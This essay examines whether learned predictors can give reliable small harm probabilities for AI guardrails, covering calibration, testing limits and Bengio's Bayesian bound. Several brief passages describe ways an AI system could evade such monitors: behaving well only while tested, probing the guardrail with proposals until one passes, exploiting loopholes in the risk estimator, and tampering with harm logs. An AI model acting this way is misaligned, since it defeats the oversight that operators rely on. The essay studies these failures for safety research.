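# Can learned predictors give trustworthy small probabilities of harm for novel actions?

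## Blocking an action when its predicted chance of harm is too high

In AI safety, a guardrail is a procedure that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks the ones that look too dangerous. The action may be a command on a computer, a movement of a robot arm or an answer to a question. Some guardrails follow fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden commands. Others use a predictor, usually a neural network, to estimate the probability that the action, in its context, leads to a specified bad outcome. This is the action's harm probability. If the estimate is above a small limit, the guardrail blocks the action. Such a guardrail is reliable only if the predictor's small probabilities are accurate, including for actions unlike any in its training data.

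Simple versions of this safeguard already exist. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, includes a language-model guardrail that uses the user's instruction and the current state of the interface to class a proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If the guardrail blocks the action, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes something else. *CORA* (2026) uses a numerical threshold for agents that operate a phone. A model gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, and the agent carries out the action only if the score is at or below the threshold.

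*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues that AI systems need a check on every action as well as tests before release, because tests are only spot checks. A failed test is informative, but a system that passes may still be dangerous. Conditions in use differ from those in the test, attackers try things the testers did not think of, and a capable system may recognise a test and behave well while it lasts. A guardrail evaluates each proposed action in its actual context.

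### The veto rule and its threshold

Write *x* for the context, *a* for the proposed action and *H* for the harm. The veto rule is:

block *a* in *x* if the estimated P(*H* | *x*, *a*) is greater than *C*.

The number *C* is the veto threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this form of the rule for a guardrail that weighs competing theories of the world. The guardrail can fail by letting a harmful action through (a miss) or by blocking a harmless one (a false alarm). A lower *C* means fewer misses and more false alarms.

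One way to choose *C* is to weigh the action's benefit, *b*, against the loss if the harm occurs, *L*. If the harm has probability *p*, the action is worth *b* − *pL* on average compared with doing nothing. This is positive only when *p* is below *b*/*L*, so *C* = *b*/*L*. For example, if an automated purchase saves a company $10 and the worst mistake would cost it $10 million, the company should block any purchase with a risk above 1 in a million. The formula assumes that doing nothing causes no loss and that someone can estimate *L*. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, rejects this trade-off for some harms, holding that a small expected value never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable.

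A limit that seems strict for one action can still allow a high total risk over many actions. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a 10% risk on each of 25 actions gives a 93% chance of harm, since 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93. An operator can set a limit δ on the total risk and allow each of *N* actions a risk of at most δ/*N*. This keeps the total within δ because the probability that at least one action causes harm is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For a million actions, a total limit of 1% allows each action a 1 in 100 million chance of harm.

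Aviation has worked this way for decades. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. Dividing that among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident gives a limit of 1 in a billion per hour for each condition. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for American manufacturers, gives the same figure. It warns that a calculation that meets the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen, and that the numbers are only for hazards that engineers can control statistically. These cautions apply more strongly to learned predictors, because an aircraft maker can often base its estimate on the known failure rates of valves and circuits, while a neural network judging an action that nobody has tried has no comparable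 data.

Adding up risks is safe even when the actions have a common cause of failure, but multiplying them can understate the danger. Suppose two safeguards fail 10% and 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together 2% of the time, but if they share a cause, they can fail together up to 10% of the time. *R-BED* therefore uses the whole interval from 0 to 10% until someone has shown that the failures are independent. The FAA also asks manufacturers to analyze separately whether failures they treat as independent really are.

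An absolute limit can also block every available action, because in some situations every option is risky. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares two versions of a filter on an agent's actions. With an absolute threshold of 0.6, an action passes if its chance of avoiding an unsafe state is at least 60%. With a relative threshold of 0.6, it passes if its chance is at least 0.6 times that of the best available action, so when the best action has a 75% chance, one with a 45% chance also passes. The relative rule always leaves at least one option, but it lets through worse actions when even the best one is risky.

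The newest version of Bengio's proposal also uses a relative threshold. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare the predicted log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it declines to answer (abstains). The system withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so for small probabilities the difference is close to the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A tenfold increase therefore adds about 2.3, whether it is from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 or from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million. A separate limit covers the added risk of the whole deployment. All of this assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice, but a system steering a car at motorway speed could cause a crash by abstaining. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge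 that the assumption does not hold everywhere.

### Calibration belongs to a set of forecasts

The threshold is useful only if actions with an estimated harm probability of 1 in a million cause harm at a rate of about 1 in a million. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) defines a score *s* as calibrated if P(*Y* = 1 | *s*(*X*) = *r*) = *r* for every value *r*. For example, 3% of all cases with a score of 3% have the outcome. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) uses the term average calibration for a weaker property, which requires only that the mean forecast equal the overall rate of the event.

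Both are statements about many forecasts at once. A single action either causes harm or does not, and neither outcome can show that 1 in a million was the right number for it. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, bases an account of probability on this. If forecasts *p*ᵢ are calibrated for a set of events, their sum equals the number of those events that occur, so a user can learn from them how many events to expect but not which ones.

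That gap is a serious problem for a guardrail, though harmless to an insurer. Suppose a system takes a million actions. 999,900 are familiar and each carry a 1 in a million risk of harm, while the other 100 are novel and each carry a 10% risk. The familiar actions cause about one harm in total and the novel ones about ten, so the average risk is about 11 in a million. Suppose also that a predictor forecasts this average for every action.

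| Actions | Number | True harm probability | Expected harms | Forecast for each action | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 11 times too high |
| Novel | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1.1 in 100,000 | about 9,000 times too low |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 on average | 11 | 1.1 in 100,000 | none |

The predictor is calibrated, even under the strict definition, because it assigns every action the same probability and that probability matches the frequency of harm. Yet a guardrail with *C* at 1 in 10,000 allows every action, including the 100 that cause ten of the eleven harms. Lowering *C* to 1 in 100,000 blocks every action, and no value of *C* blocks only those 100.

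According to Höltgen, decisions based on expected utility turn out best if, for each policy being compared, the forecasts are calibrated on each set of events that share the same stakes. In the example, the forecasts meet this condition for the policy of performing every action, where they correctly total eleven harms. They don't meet it for the policy of skipping the novel actions, where they still total almost exactly eleven although the true number is one. An operator who trusted the predictor would therefore see no reason to skip the novel actions.

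Hu shows that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because for any imperfect predictor one can define a group that contains just the cases it gets wrong. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates it with a woman called Alice, whose chance of dying within a year depends on which of her many groups one uses to estimate it. Similarly, an action may be at once a file deletion, a request from a trusted customer and something the agent does at three in the morning, and each of these groups has its own record of harm. Developers have to choose which groups to check, and the group that matters most for a guardrail, novel actions, has the fewest records.

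Forecasters of rare events face a closely related problem. Allen (2026) notes in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* that forecasts can be calibrated overall but unreliable for extreme events, which are often the ones that matter for decisions. Meteorologists therefore also check tail calibration, which is calibration on extreme outcomes alone.

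### Chance in the world and gaps in knowledge

A forecast of 1% can reflect chance in the world (aleatoric uncertainty), which more data would not remove, or the predictor's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), which more data could remove. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to world models, which are learned models that predict the results of an action.

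Two actions can have the same 1% predicted chance of harm for different reasons. People have performed the first a hundred thousand times, and it has gone wrong in one case out of a hundred, so its 1% is aleatoric. Nobody has performed the second. The predictor assigns 99% probability to a theory on which it is perfectly safe and 1% to a theory on which it always causes disaster, so its 1% is epistemic. If each action is performed a hundred times, each causes one harm on average. But the first has a 63% chance of causing at least one harm, while the second has a 99% chance of causing none and a 1% chance of causing a hundred.

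The split has an exact form. Let θ be the true harm rate, about which the predictor is unsure, and let *p* be the average of θ over the predictor's beliefs. The total variance of the outcome is then

*p*(1 − *p*) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ),

where the first term on the right is aleatoric and the second epistemic. The left side is 0.0099 for both actions. For the well-known action all of it sits in the first term, and for the untried action all of it sits in the second.

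The veto rule depends only on *p*, so it treats the untried action and the well-known one alike. Arguably it should treat them differently, because a single supervised trial would show whether the untried action is harmful but teach us almost nothing about the well-known one. An estimate that rests on ignorance also depends heavily on how the predictor divided its belief between theories, and a small change in that division can change the estimate by a factor of a hundred. To address this, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a Bayesian guardrail that evaluates an action under a pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

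The boundary between the two kinds is less firm than the formula suggests, because what counts as irreducible depends on what the predictor measures. Höltgen argues that every probability depends on a model, even those that seem to be facts about the world, and gives roulette as an example. Most players treat the wheel as pure chance, but in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted it better than chance and used it in casinos.

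### Three kinds of novelty

An action is novel here if the predictor has no comparable cases. This can happen in three ways, some easier for a guardrail to detect than others. The example for all three is an office assistant, an AI agent with access to a company's files.

Suppose someone asks the assistant to operate the control panel of a water pump, and neither the screen nor the commands resemble its training data. The predictor will still produce a number for this out-of-distribution input, because a neural network produces one for any input. But the unfamiliarity is at least visible in the input, so a detector could use it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of Bengio's programme, notes that a conditional probability becomes undefined when the scenario it is conditioned on has a probability of effectively zero, and proposes that the guardrail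 reject such queries.

**The chance of harm can change while the input stays the same.** The assistant has emptied a temporary folder thousands of times without trouble. Last week a colleague installed a program that keeps the only copy of the customer records there. The screen and the command look the same, but P(*H* | *x*, *a*) has gone from nearly zero to nearly one. The predictor can't detect this from the input, so it needs either new outcomes or knowledge about the program. The predictor can also miss an observable change if it has dropped that change from its internal summary of the situation. Wang and colleagues describe a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and drives into the obstacle.

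An action can be new because it combines familiar parts. Suppose an AI assistant often copies databases to a shared folder and often opens shared folders to outside contractors, but has never done both to the same folder. Doing both would give the contractors access to the database, yet a check that looks at one command at a time would find nothing unusual. Training data cannot cover all such combinations, because 1,000 commands form a billion sequences of three, and a log of a million of these sequences contains at most 0.1% of them. A predictor therefore has to estimate the risk of a combination from data on its parts, and this goes wrong when the harm comes from how the parts interact.

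Novel actions matter more because an agent looking for a way to finish its task does not choose among them at random. Wang and colleagues warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A guardrail adds to this effect because it lets through actions whose risk the predictor wrongly rates as low. Suppose 1,000 candidate actions each carry a true risk of 1%, and the guardrail blocks any action with a predicted risk above 1 in 10,000. If the predictor is right about 990 of them and wrongly puts the other ten below the threshold, it is 99% accurate, but all ten actions that get past the guardrail are ones it got wrong.

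The formal results for the newest guardrail proposal do not cover this either. Bengio and colleagues prove that overconfident answers become rare among the questions that arise in deployment, provided that training converges on the right probabilities for those questions. They acknowledge that some overconfident answers can remain after any finite amount of training, and they do not address harms from honest mistakes due to lack of data. How rare overconfident answers are in practice depends on which questions are asked, and an agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes will disproportionately ask the questions that get such answers.

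### Testing for very small risks

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no harm. If the true harm probability is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication and may be tempted to conclude that they never will.

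The exact formula gives the trial counts in *R-BED*: 29 clean trials put the rate below 1 in 10, 299 below 1 in 100, and 2,995 below 1 in 1,000. Small tests therefore establish little. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, found no false admissions among 20 components and reported an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-admission rate. It adds that this limit does not apply to kinds of component outside the sample.

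By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the chance of harm is below 1 in 100 million takes 300 million harmless trials. At one trial a second, that is nine and a half years, and a single harm raises the requirement to about 474 million trials. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The trials also have to come from the conditions in which the system will work. A novel action has no comparable trials, so the 95% upper limit on its chance of harm is 100%.

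When a harm takes several steps, a clean test record on each step also needs careful interpretation, because the risk depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages, where an AI agent has failed all ten of its test attempts at each stage. This record keeps the chance of completing the task below 1% for up to 169 attempts in deployment if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only for up to ten if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that no hidden factor makes the agent better at the task in deployment than in the tests, and the tests cannot check this assumption.

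Tests that find no harm barely distinguish between very small harm rates unless the number of prompts is very large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, a given harm rate and half that rate, after 520 test prompts without harm. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the result favours the lower one by a factor of about 14. If they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, the factor is barely above 1. With 100,000 harm-free prompts, the factor reaches two only if the higher rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. By the same formula, a higher rate of 1 in 100 million would require about 139 million prompts.

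Kaur suggests getting around this problem by making each test better at distinguishing unsafe systems from safe ones. If a procedure draws harmful behaviour from an unsafe system 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time, one run without harmful behaviour multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. This is a good argument for using skilled attackers rather than long lists of prompts. Better tests help less with novel actions, because nobody knows how often a procedure would expose a kind of failure that has never occurred. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this by bounding the total probability of all the failure types that testing has not yet found. The bound applies only to the range of situations from which the testers drew their sample, so it doesn't cover new ones either.

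Prior knowledge can take the place of trials, as engineers' knowledge of their components does in aviation. But when no harm has been observed, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that different priors, all meant to be neutral, can lead to conflicting advice. After 100 trials without harm, a uniform prior over the harm rate gives an average estimate of about 1%, while Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, gives about 0.5%. The disagreement is mild here because 1% is not a very small probability. When the estimate has to be 1 in 100 million and there are only a few thousand trials, nearly all of the precision comes from the prior.

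Exposing a bad estimate takes far fewer trials than confirming a good one. In the example of the million actions, the predictor gave the novel actions a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of harm when the true chance was 10%. Testers would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm in 29 trials of novel actions, but they would have had to know which actions to single out and to run them where harm had no real consequences.

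### Errors that average scores hardly register

Developers usually compare predictors by their average score over many forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the two most common scores. For a forecast *p* and an outcome *y* of 1 or 0, the Brier score is (*p* − *y*)². The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both scores reward honest forecasts on average, but they penalize mistakes by different amounts.

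Let the true probability be *q* and the forecast *p*. The expected Brier penalty, over and above what a perfect forecast would incur, is (*p* − *q*)². If the truth is 1 in 1,000 and the forecast 1 in a million, this comes to about 0.000001. A forecaster who says 50.1% for a fair coin pays the same. The expected logarithmic penalty is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

which is about 0.006 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. That is better, but it equals the penalty for calling a fair coin at 55%. For a guardrail with a threshold of 1 in 100,000, misjudging the coin makes no difference, while the thousandfold underestimate turns a block into a pass.

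*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the rest gets a Brier score of about 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events and modest skill on the rest gets about 0.1, which is better because lower scores are better. *The problem with the Brier score* goes further and argues that the score can favor a forecast of zero for something that sometimes happens. Suppose an event has a 10% chance. Compared with forecasting 10%, a forecast of zero raises the expected penalty by 0.01 and a forecast of 25% raises it by 0.0225, but only the forecast of zero would lead a guardrail to ignore the risk completely.

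The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event occurs. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) prefers it for rare events because it is more sensitive to small probabilities. But it can only penalize a forecast for being too low if some events occur. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before looking at any observations, whether a score could distinguish rival forecasts with the amount of data expected. It runs this check for events with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and between 2,000 and 20,000 observations. At 1 in 100 million, a test set of that size will almost certainly contain no events, and then even the logarithmic score ranks the lowest forecast first.

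Averaging over familiar cases makes the penalty even smaller. In the earlier example of a million actions, the predictor that gives every action the same 1.1 in 100,000 chance of harm does worse than a perfect one by 0.000001 on the average Brier score and by less than 0.0001 nats on the average logarithmic score. A developer comparing the two on a leaderboard would probably consider them tied.

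## A Bayesian upper bound on the probability of harm

Trials and average scores cannot confirm a very small probability of harm for an action that nobody has tried. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which Bengio and colleagues published in the 2025 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, seeks a mathematical guarantee instead. It assumes a predictor with many theories of how the world works and the exact probability of each given the data. Such a predictor has a basis for predicting the effects of a new action, because a theory can apply to cases that are not in the data, as mechanics applies to a bridge that nobody has built.

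The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose uses the highest probability of harm given by any theory that is still plausible. They explain it with a committee in which each member has a theory to explain the data and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one who is right may lose. If they instead adopt the highest harm probability that any member gives, it can't be lower than the right member's. But one member with an implausible theory could then block every action, so members whose theories fit the data badly should be excluded.

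### Averaging over theories or taking the worst plausible one

Each theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ). As data *D* arrive, its posterior P(τ | *D*) is proportional to the prior times the probability the theory assigned to the data. The ordinary Bayesian forecast of harm is the average of the theories' probabilities of harm, weighted by their posteriors.

The cautious estimate needs a definition of "plausible". Rank the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest. The theory in *n*th place belongs to the plausible set if

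P(τₙ | *D*) ≥ α × [P(τ₁ | *D*) + … + P(τₙ | *D*)],

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. A smaller α keeps more theories in the set.

Suppose the office assistant proposes to empty the temporary folder, and the harm is the permanent loss of the customer records. The predictor has five theories about the folder:

| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability | Posterior needed at α = 0.1 | Posterior needed at α = 0.02 |
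|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no program keeps records there | 0.6 | 0.000001 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| B: a program keeps spare copies there | 0.25 | 0.00001 | 0.085 | 0.017 |
| C: the only copy is there for half an hour a day | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.019 |
| D: the only copy is there for half of each day | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.0198 |
| E: the folder points to an empty disk | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

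The average harm probability is about 0.022, and theory D contributes 0.02 of it. At α = 0.1 the plausible set is A, B and C, so the cautious estimate is 0.02. At α = 0.02 the set also includes theory D, so the estimate rises to 0.5.

At α = 0.1 the cautious estimate is slightly lower than the average, because the average includes theory D and the plausible set does not. With a veto threshold of 0.021, the averaging guardrail would block the action but the cautious one would allow it. The safety of taking a maximum therefore depends on the choice of α.

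### Why the true theory stays in the set

The simplest result, Proposition 3.3, applies to data that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It selects the theory τ̃ with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, which in the table is theory D. If the true theory τ\* has a prior above zero, then with probability 1 there is some number of observations *N* after which

P(*H* | *x*, τ\*, *D*) ≤ P(*H* | *x*, τ̃, *D*),

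where the context *x* includes the proposed action. The proof is short. With enough data, τ\* has the highest posterior of all. The product for τ̃ is at least as high as the product for τ\*, although its posterior is no higher, so its harm probability must be at least as high.

The proposition gives no value for *N*, which can be very large for rare actions. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory over a rival by their relative entropy, which is tiny if they disagree only about something rare. Suppose they disagree only about one action, which appears in one in a million observations. The true theory gives it a 1% chance of harm, and the rival gives it a one in a million chance. The expected evidence then takes about 36 million observations to reach odds of 20 to 1.

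An agent's data are not independent draws anyway, because what it observes depends on what it has done. Proposition 4.2 does without this assumption. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(τ\* | *D*) ≥ δ × P(τ\*) at every point in time.

For example, if the true theory has a prior of 20%, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 1%. The proof uses the inverse of the posterior, 1/P(τ\* | *D*), which does not rise on average when the data come from τ\*. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse to a fairly priced share. If the share had more than a 5% chance of rising twentyfold, buyers could expect a profit, so the price would not be fair. They also show that the bound is close to the best possible in general,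 by constructing a case in which the first observation is misleading with probability δ and no later observation corrects it.

Proposition 4.5 turns this into a bound on harm. If α < δ × P(τ\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and in every context,

P(*H* | *x*, τ\*, *D*) ≤ the highest P(*H* | *x*, τ, *D*) in the plausible set.

τ\* always passes the test because its posterior stays above α and the sum in the definition of the set never exceeds 1.

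The condition on α is strict even in the small example. If the five theories started with equal priors of 0.2, α = 0.1 requires δ to be above 0.5, so the guaranteed probability is below 50%. At α = 0.02 it is just under 90%. A 95% guarantee requires α below 0.01, which keeps all five theories in the set.

The total risk is easy to limit because one δ covers the agent's whole lifetime. If the guardrail allows only actions whose cautious estimate is at most *C*, the chance of any harm in *N* actions is at most δ + *NC*. An operator who accepts a total risk of 1% over a million actions could set δ at 0.5% and *C* at 5 in a billion. But an operator who wants a total risk of 1 in a million needs a δ below 1 in a million, which requires an α below a millionth of the true theory's prior.

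### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown rewards. Their bandit has ten arms, and the agent can see which of ten features each arm has. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features are rewarded, so there are 1,024 candidate vectors, all with the same prior probability. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and the agent receives that average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 each time it chooses the arm.

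If a reward is higher than the best arm's average, the bandit explodes and the agent dies, so arms with higher average rewards are more dangerous. A pull of the best arm causes an explosion 50% of the time, compared with 16%, 2.3% and 0.13% for arms whose average rewards are 1, 2 and 3 lower. The agent acts for up to 25 steps and favours the arms it predicts will give the highest rewards. At each step, a guardrail removes the arms whose estimated harm probability is above *C*, and the episode ends if no arm is left.

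The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several values of *C*. One used the posterior average. Another used Proposition 3.3, although the data violate its independence assumption. A third used the plausible set of Proposition 4.5, with different values of α. The fourth was given the true vector and served as a benchmark.

The cheating guardrail's estimates were perfect, but a fair number of agents still died at *C* = 0.1 because the threshold allowed risky pulls. The guardrail prevented every death only when *C* was small enough. By the odds above, an agent with *C* at 0.1 may pull an arm whose reward is two below the best, and 25 such pulls carry a 44% risk of death. With *C* at 0.01, it can only pull arms at least three below the best, and the risk over 25 pulls is at most about 3%.

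With a large α, the plausible-set guardrail usually underestimated the harm of dangerous actions. This also follows from the definition of the set. At the first step, all 1,024 vectors have the same posterior, so the *n*th vector is included only if *n* is at most 1/α. At α = 0.1, that leaves ten vectors, picked by an arbitrary tie-break, and the true one has about a 1% chance of being among them. A 95% guarantee would need an α below about 1 in 20,000, which keeps every vector at the start. For the same observations, a smaller α can only raise the harm estimates, so the agent has fewer arms to choose from and earns less reward.

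In the experiment, the true vector is one of the candidates, and a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. These conditions are ideal for the guardrails, so the experiment illustrates the mathematics but does not test whether a learned predictor could meet the assumptions.

### The truth must be among the theories

All three propositions assume realizability, which means that the predictor's set of theories includes the true one, with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example without it, in which harm occurs half of the time but the predictor has only two theories, one with a harm rate of 40% and one with 60%. The relative evidence for the two theories follows a random walk, so the predictor repeatedly becomes almost certain of one and then the other. Whenever the 60% theory drops out of the plausible set, the guardrail's upper bound is 40%, which is below the true rate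 of 50%.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted on an online forum, argues that this assumption makes the guarantee circular. Checking it would require verifying that the system's theories model the world well enough to predict harm, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. The critique adds that the bound has no approximate version that holds if the assumption fails. Bengio and colleagues do have a partial fallback, since with independent data the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. This gives no bound on harm, however, because a theory can be close on average and badly wrong about a rare action.

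The charge of circularity is weaker if the set of theories is very broad. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues allow any causal model that natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length can express. They argue that this set includes every known scientific model. Nobody then has to check a particular list of theories, but they still have to assume that the true theory is expressible.

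However, with so many theories, most priors must be tiny, and the prior favoured in the 2026 paper shrinks exponentially with the length of a theory's description. If each extra bit halves the prior, a true theory that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior of about 1 in 10³⁰. A 95% guarantee then needs an α below about 4 in 10³². A realistic theory of one office would take far more than 100 bits.

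With an α this small, the guardrail would miss almost no novel harms, but only because it would block almost every novel action. A rival theory can copy the true one and add a clause under which a particular untried action causes a catastrophe. Both theories fit all past data equally well, so experience with other actions never changes the odds between them. If the clause takes 20 bits, the rival's posterior is about a millionth of the true theory's, which is far above α. The rival therefore stays in the plausible set, the cautious estimate for the action is close to 1, and the guardrail blocks it. The same happens to every untried action for which a short clause can describe a catastrophe.

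Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems. They don't yet know how a guardrail can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe a cautious agent that hands over to a safe mentor when the value it predicts falls below a fixed threshold. True rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also believes a huge loss is possible. After a long run of high rewards it has much to lose, so it avoids novel schemes that could plausibly lead to that loss. A guardrail could similarly refer untried actions to a person instead of refusing them, but that person would have to judge those actions with no more direct experience of them than the agent has.

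### Computing the posterior and defining harm

One of Bengio's co-authors introduced the paper on a forum for AI safety researchers and anticipated their main objection, that obtaining the Bayesian predictor is the hard part. The co-author agreed, and described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

Nobody can calculate an exact posterior over all the theories that a program can express. The plan is to train a neural network to output posterior probabilities directly, which is called amortised inference. Bengio hopes that such networks will approach the true posterior as they get more computing power, without needing unlimited data. If so, guardrails would improve as AI systems grow. But more computing power can't add facts missing from the data, so for a novel action the network would approach a posterior that may be very uncertain or wrong.

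The cautious estimate is harder to compute than the average because it can depend on a single unlikely theory. Twenty random draws from the posterior in the table would miss theory D 44% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a theory with a posterior of 1 in a million, a program would need about 3 million draws. Engineers often use a deep ensemble, a handful of separately trained networks, to roughly approximate a posterior, but it would almost certainly miss such a theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling methods that concentrate on the relevant theories. They also suggest working with partial theories, much as a careful person imagines a few ways things could go wrong.

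The network will make errors whatever the method, and the proofs do not cover them. Bengio and colleagues ask how to correct for these errors conservatively, and how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. The second problem is worse if the agent can keep proposing actions after a refusal.

The propositions also treat harm as a yes-or-no event to which every theory assigns a probability. This is easy in the bandit, where the harm is an explosion that either happens or doesn't. For an office assistant, someone has to define harm in ordinary language, and people could never label enough examples to settle every case. Bengio and colleagues propose that the predictor learn to translate such definitions into formal ones, with a probability for each possible reading. The cautious estimate would then take into account that an action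 is harmful under one plausible reading.

The record of past harms can also be wrong. A theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when the log records harm make the same predictions while the log is accurate. If the agent tampers with the log and a harm goes unrecorded, the data start to favour the theory about the log, and the predictor learns that such actions are safe. The guardrail therefore has to stop the first act of tampering. It has a chance of doing so if the definition of harm includes tampering, because before that first act the data give no reason to reject the theory about real harm.

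### The guardrail in Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit with Bengio as co-president, is trying to build such a predictor, which it calls Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a guardrail that would examine what the most capable AI systems do and block actions that may cause harm.

The predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Its training data separate facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records of what people have claimed, so it can use human writing as evidence without assuming that the writing is true. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it releases a prediction, which is meant to keep it from developing goals of its own.

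LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of the guardrail at work. A user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. The system then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so it withholds the answer.

The formal rule is the relative threshold on log-odds. If the risk without an answer were 1 in 100,000, an answer that raised it to 30% would add about 10.7 to the log-odds, and any sensible threshold would block that answer. If the user were already likely to succeed and the risk without an answer were 20%, raising it to 30% would add only 0.54. A threshold of 2.3 would allow the answer, although it adds ten percentage points to the chance of a deadly outcome.

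The rule also drops the earlier paper's central idea of searching for the worst plausible theory. It uses the predictor's estimate of the posterior probability of harm, which is an average over theories, and relies on the choice of threshold for caution. This avoids much of the overcaution, but the average can be far below the true harm probability if the true theory has a low posterior probability.

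For a novel action, the average may also depend mostly on the prior. The rival theory with the 20-bit clause contributes about 1 in a million to the estimated harm. If the theories were written in a language where the same clause takes 30 bits, the rival would contribute about 1 in a billion. With the same data, a guardrail with a threshold between these two figures would block the action in the first case and could allow it in the second.

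Bengio and colleagues counter this partly by requiring that every future event share its causal mechanism with some past event. If familiar laws govern an untried action, data about other actions provide evidence about it. The requirement is strong, because a newly installed program that behaves unlike any earlier one would violate it, unless the theories describe the program at a level where nothing is new, such as individual machine instructions.

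A forum essay, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, doubts that the predictor could learn such mechanisms. It argues that correlations cannot identify causes without causal assumptions or experiments, and that a system which never acts can't run experiments. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The essay's author answered that this would make the system an index of human knowledge and not a scientist. The objection seems too strong for familiar actions, because the training data can include experiments that people have run, but it is more convincing for actions that nobody has tried.

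### What the 2026 safety argument covers

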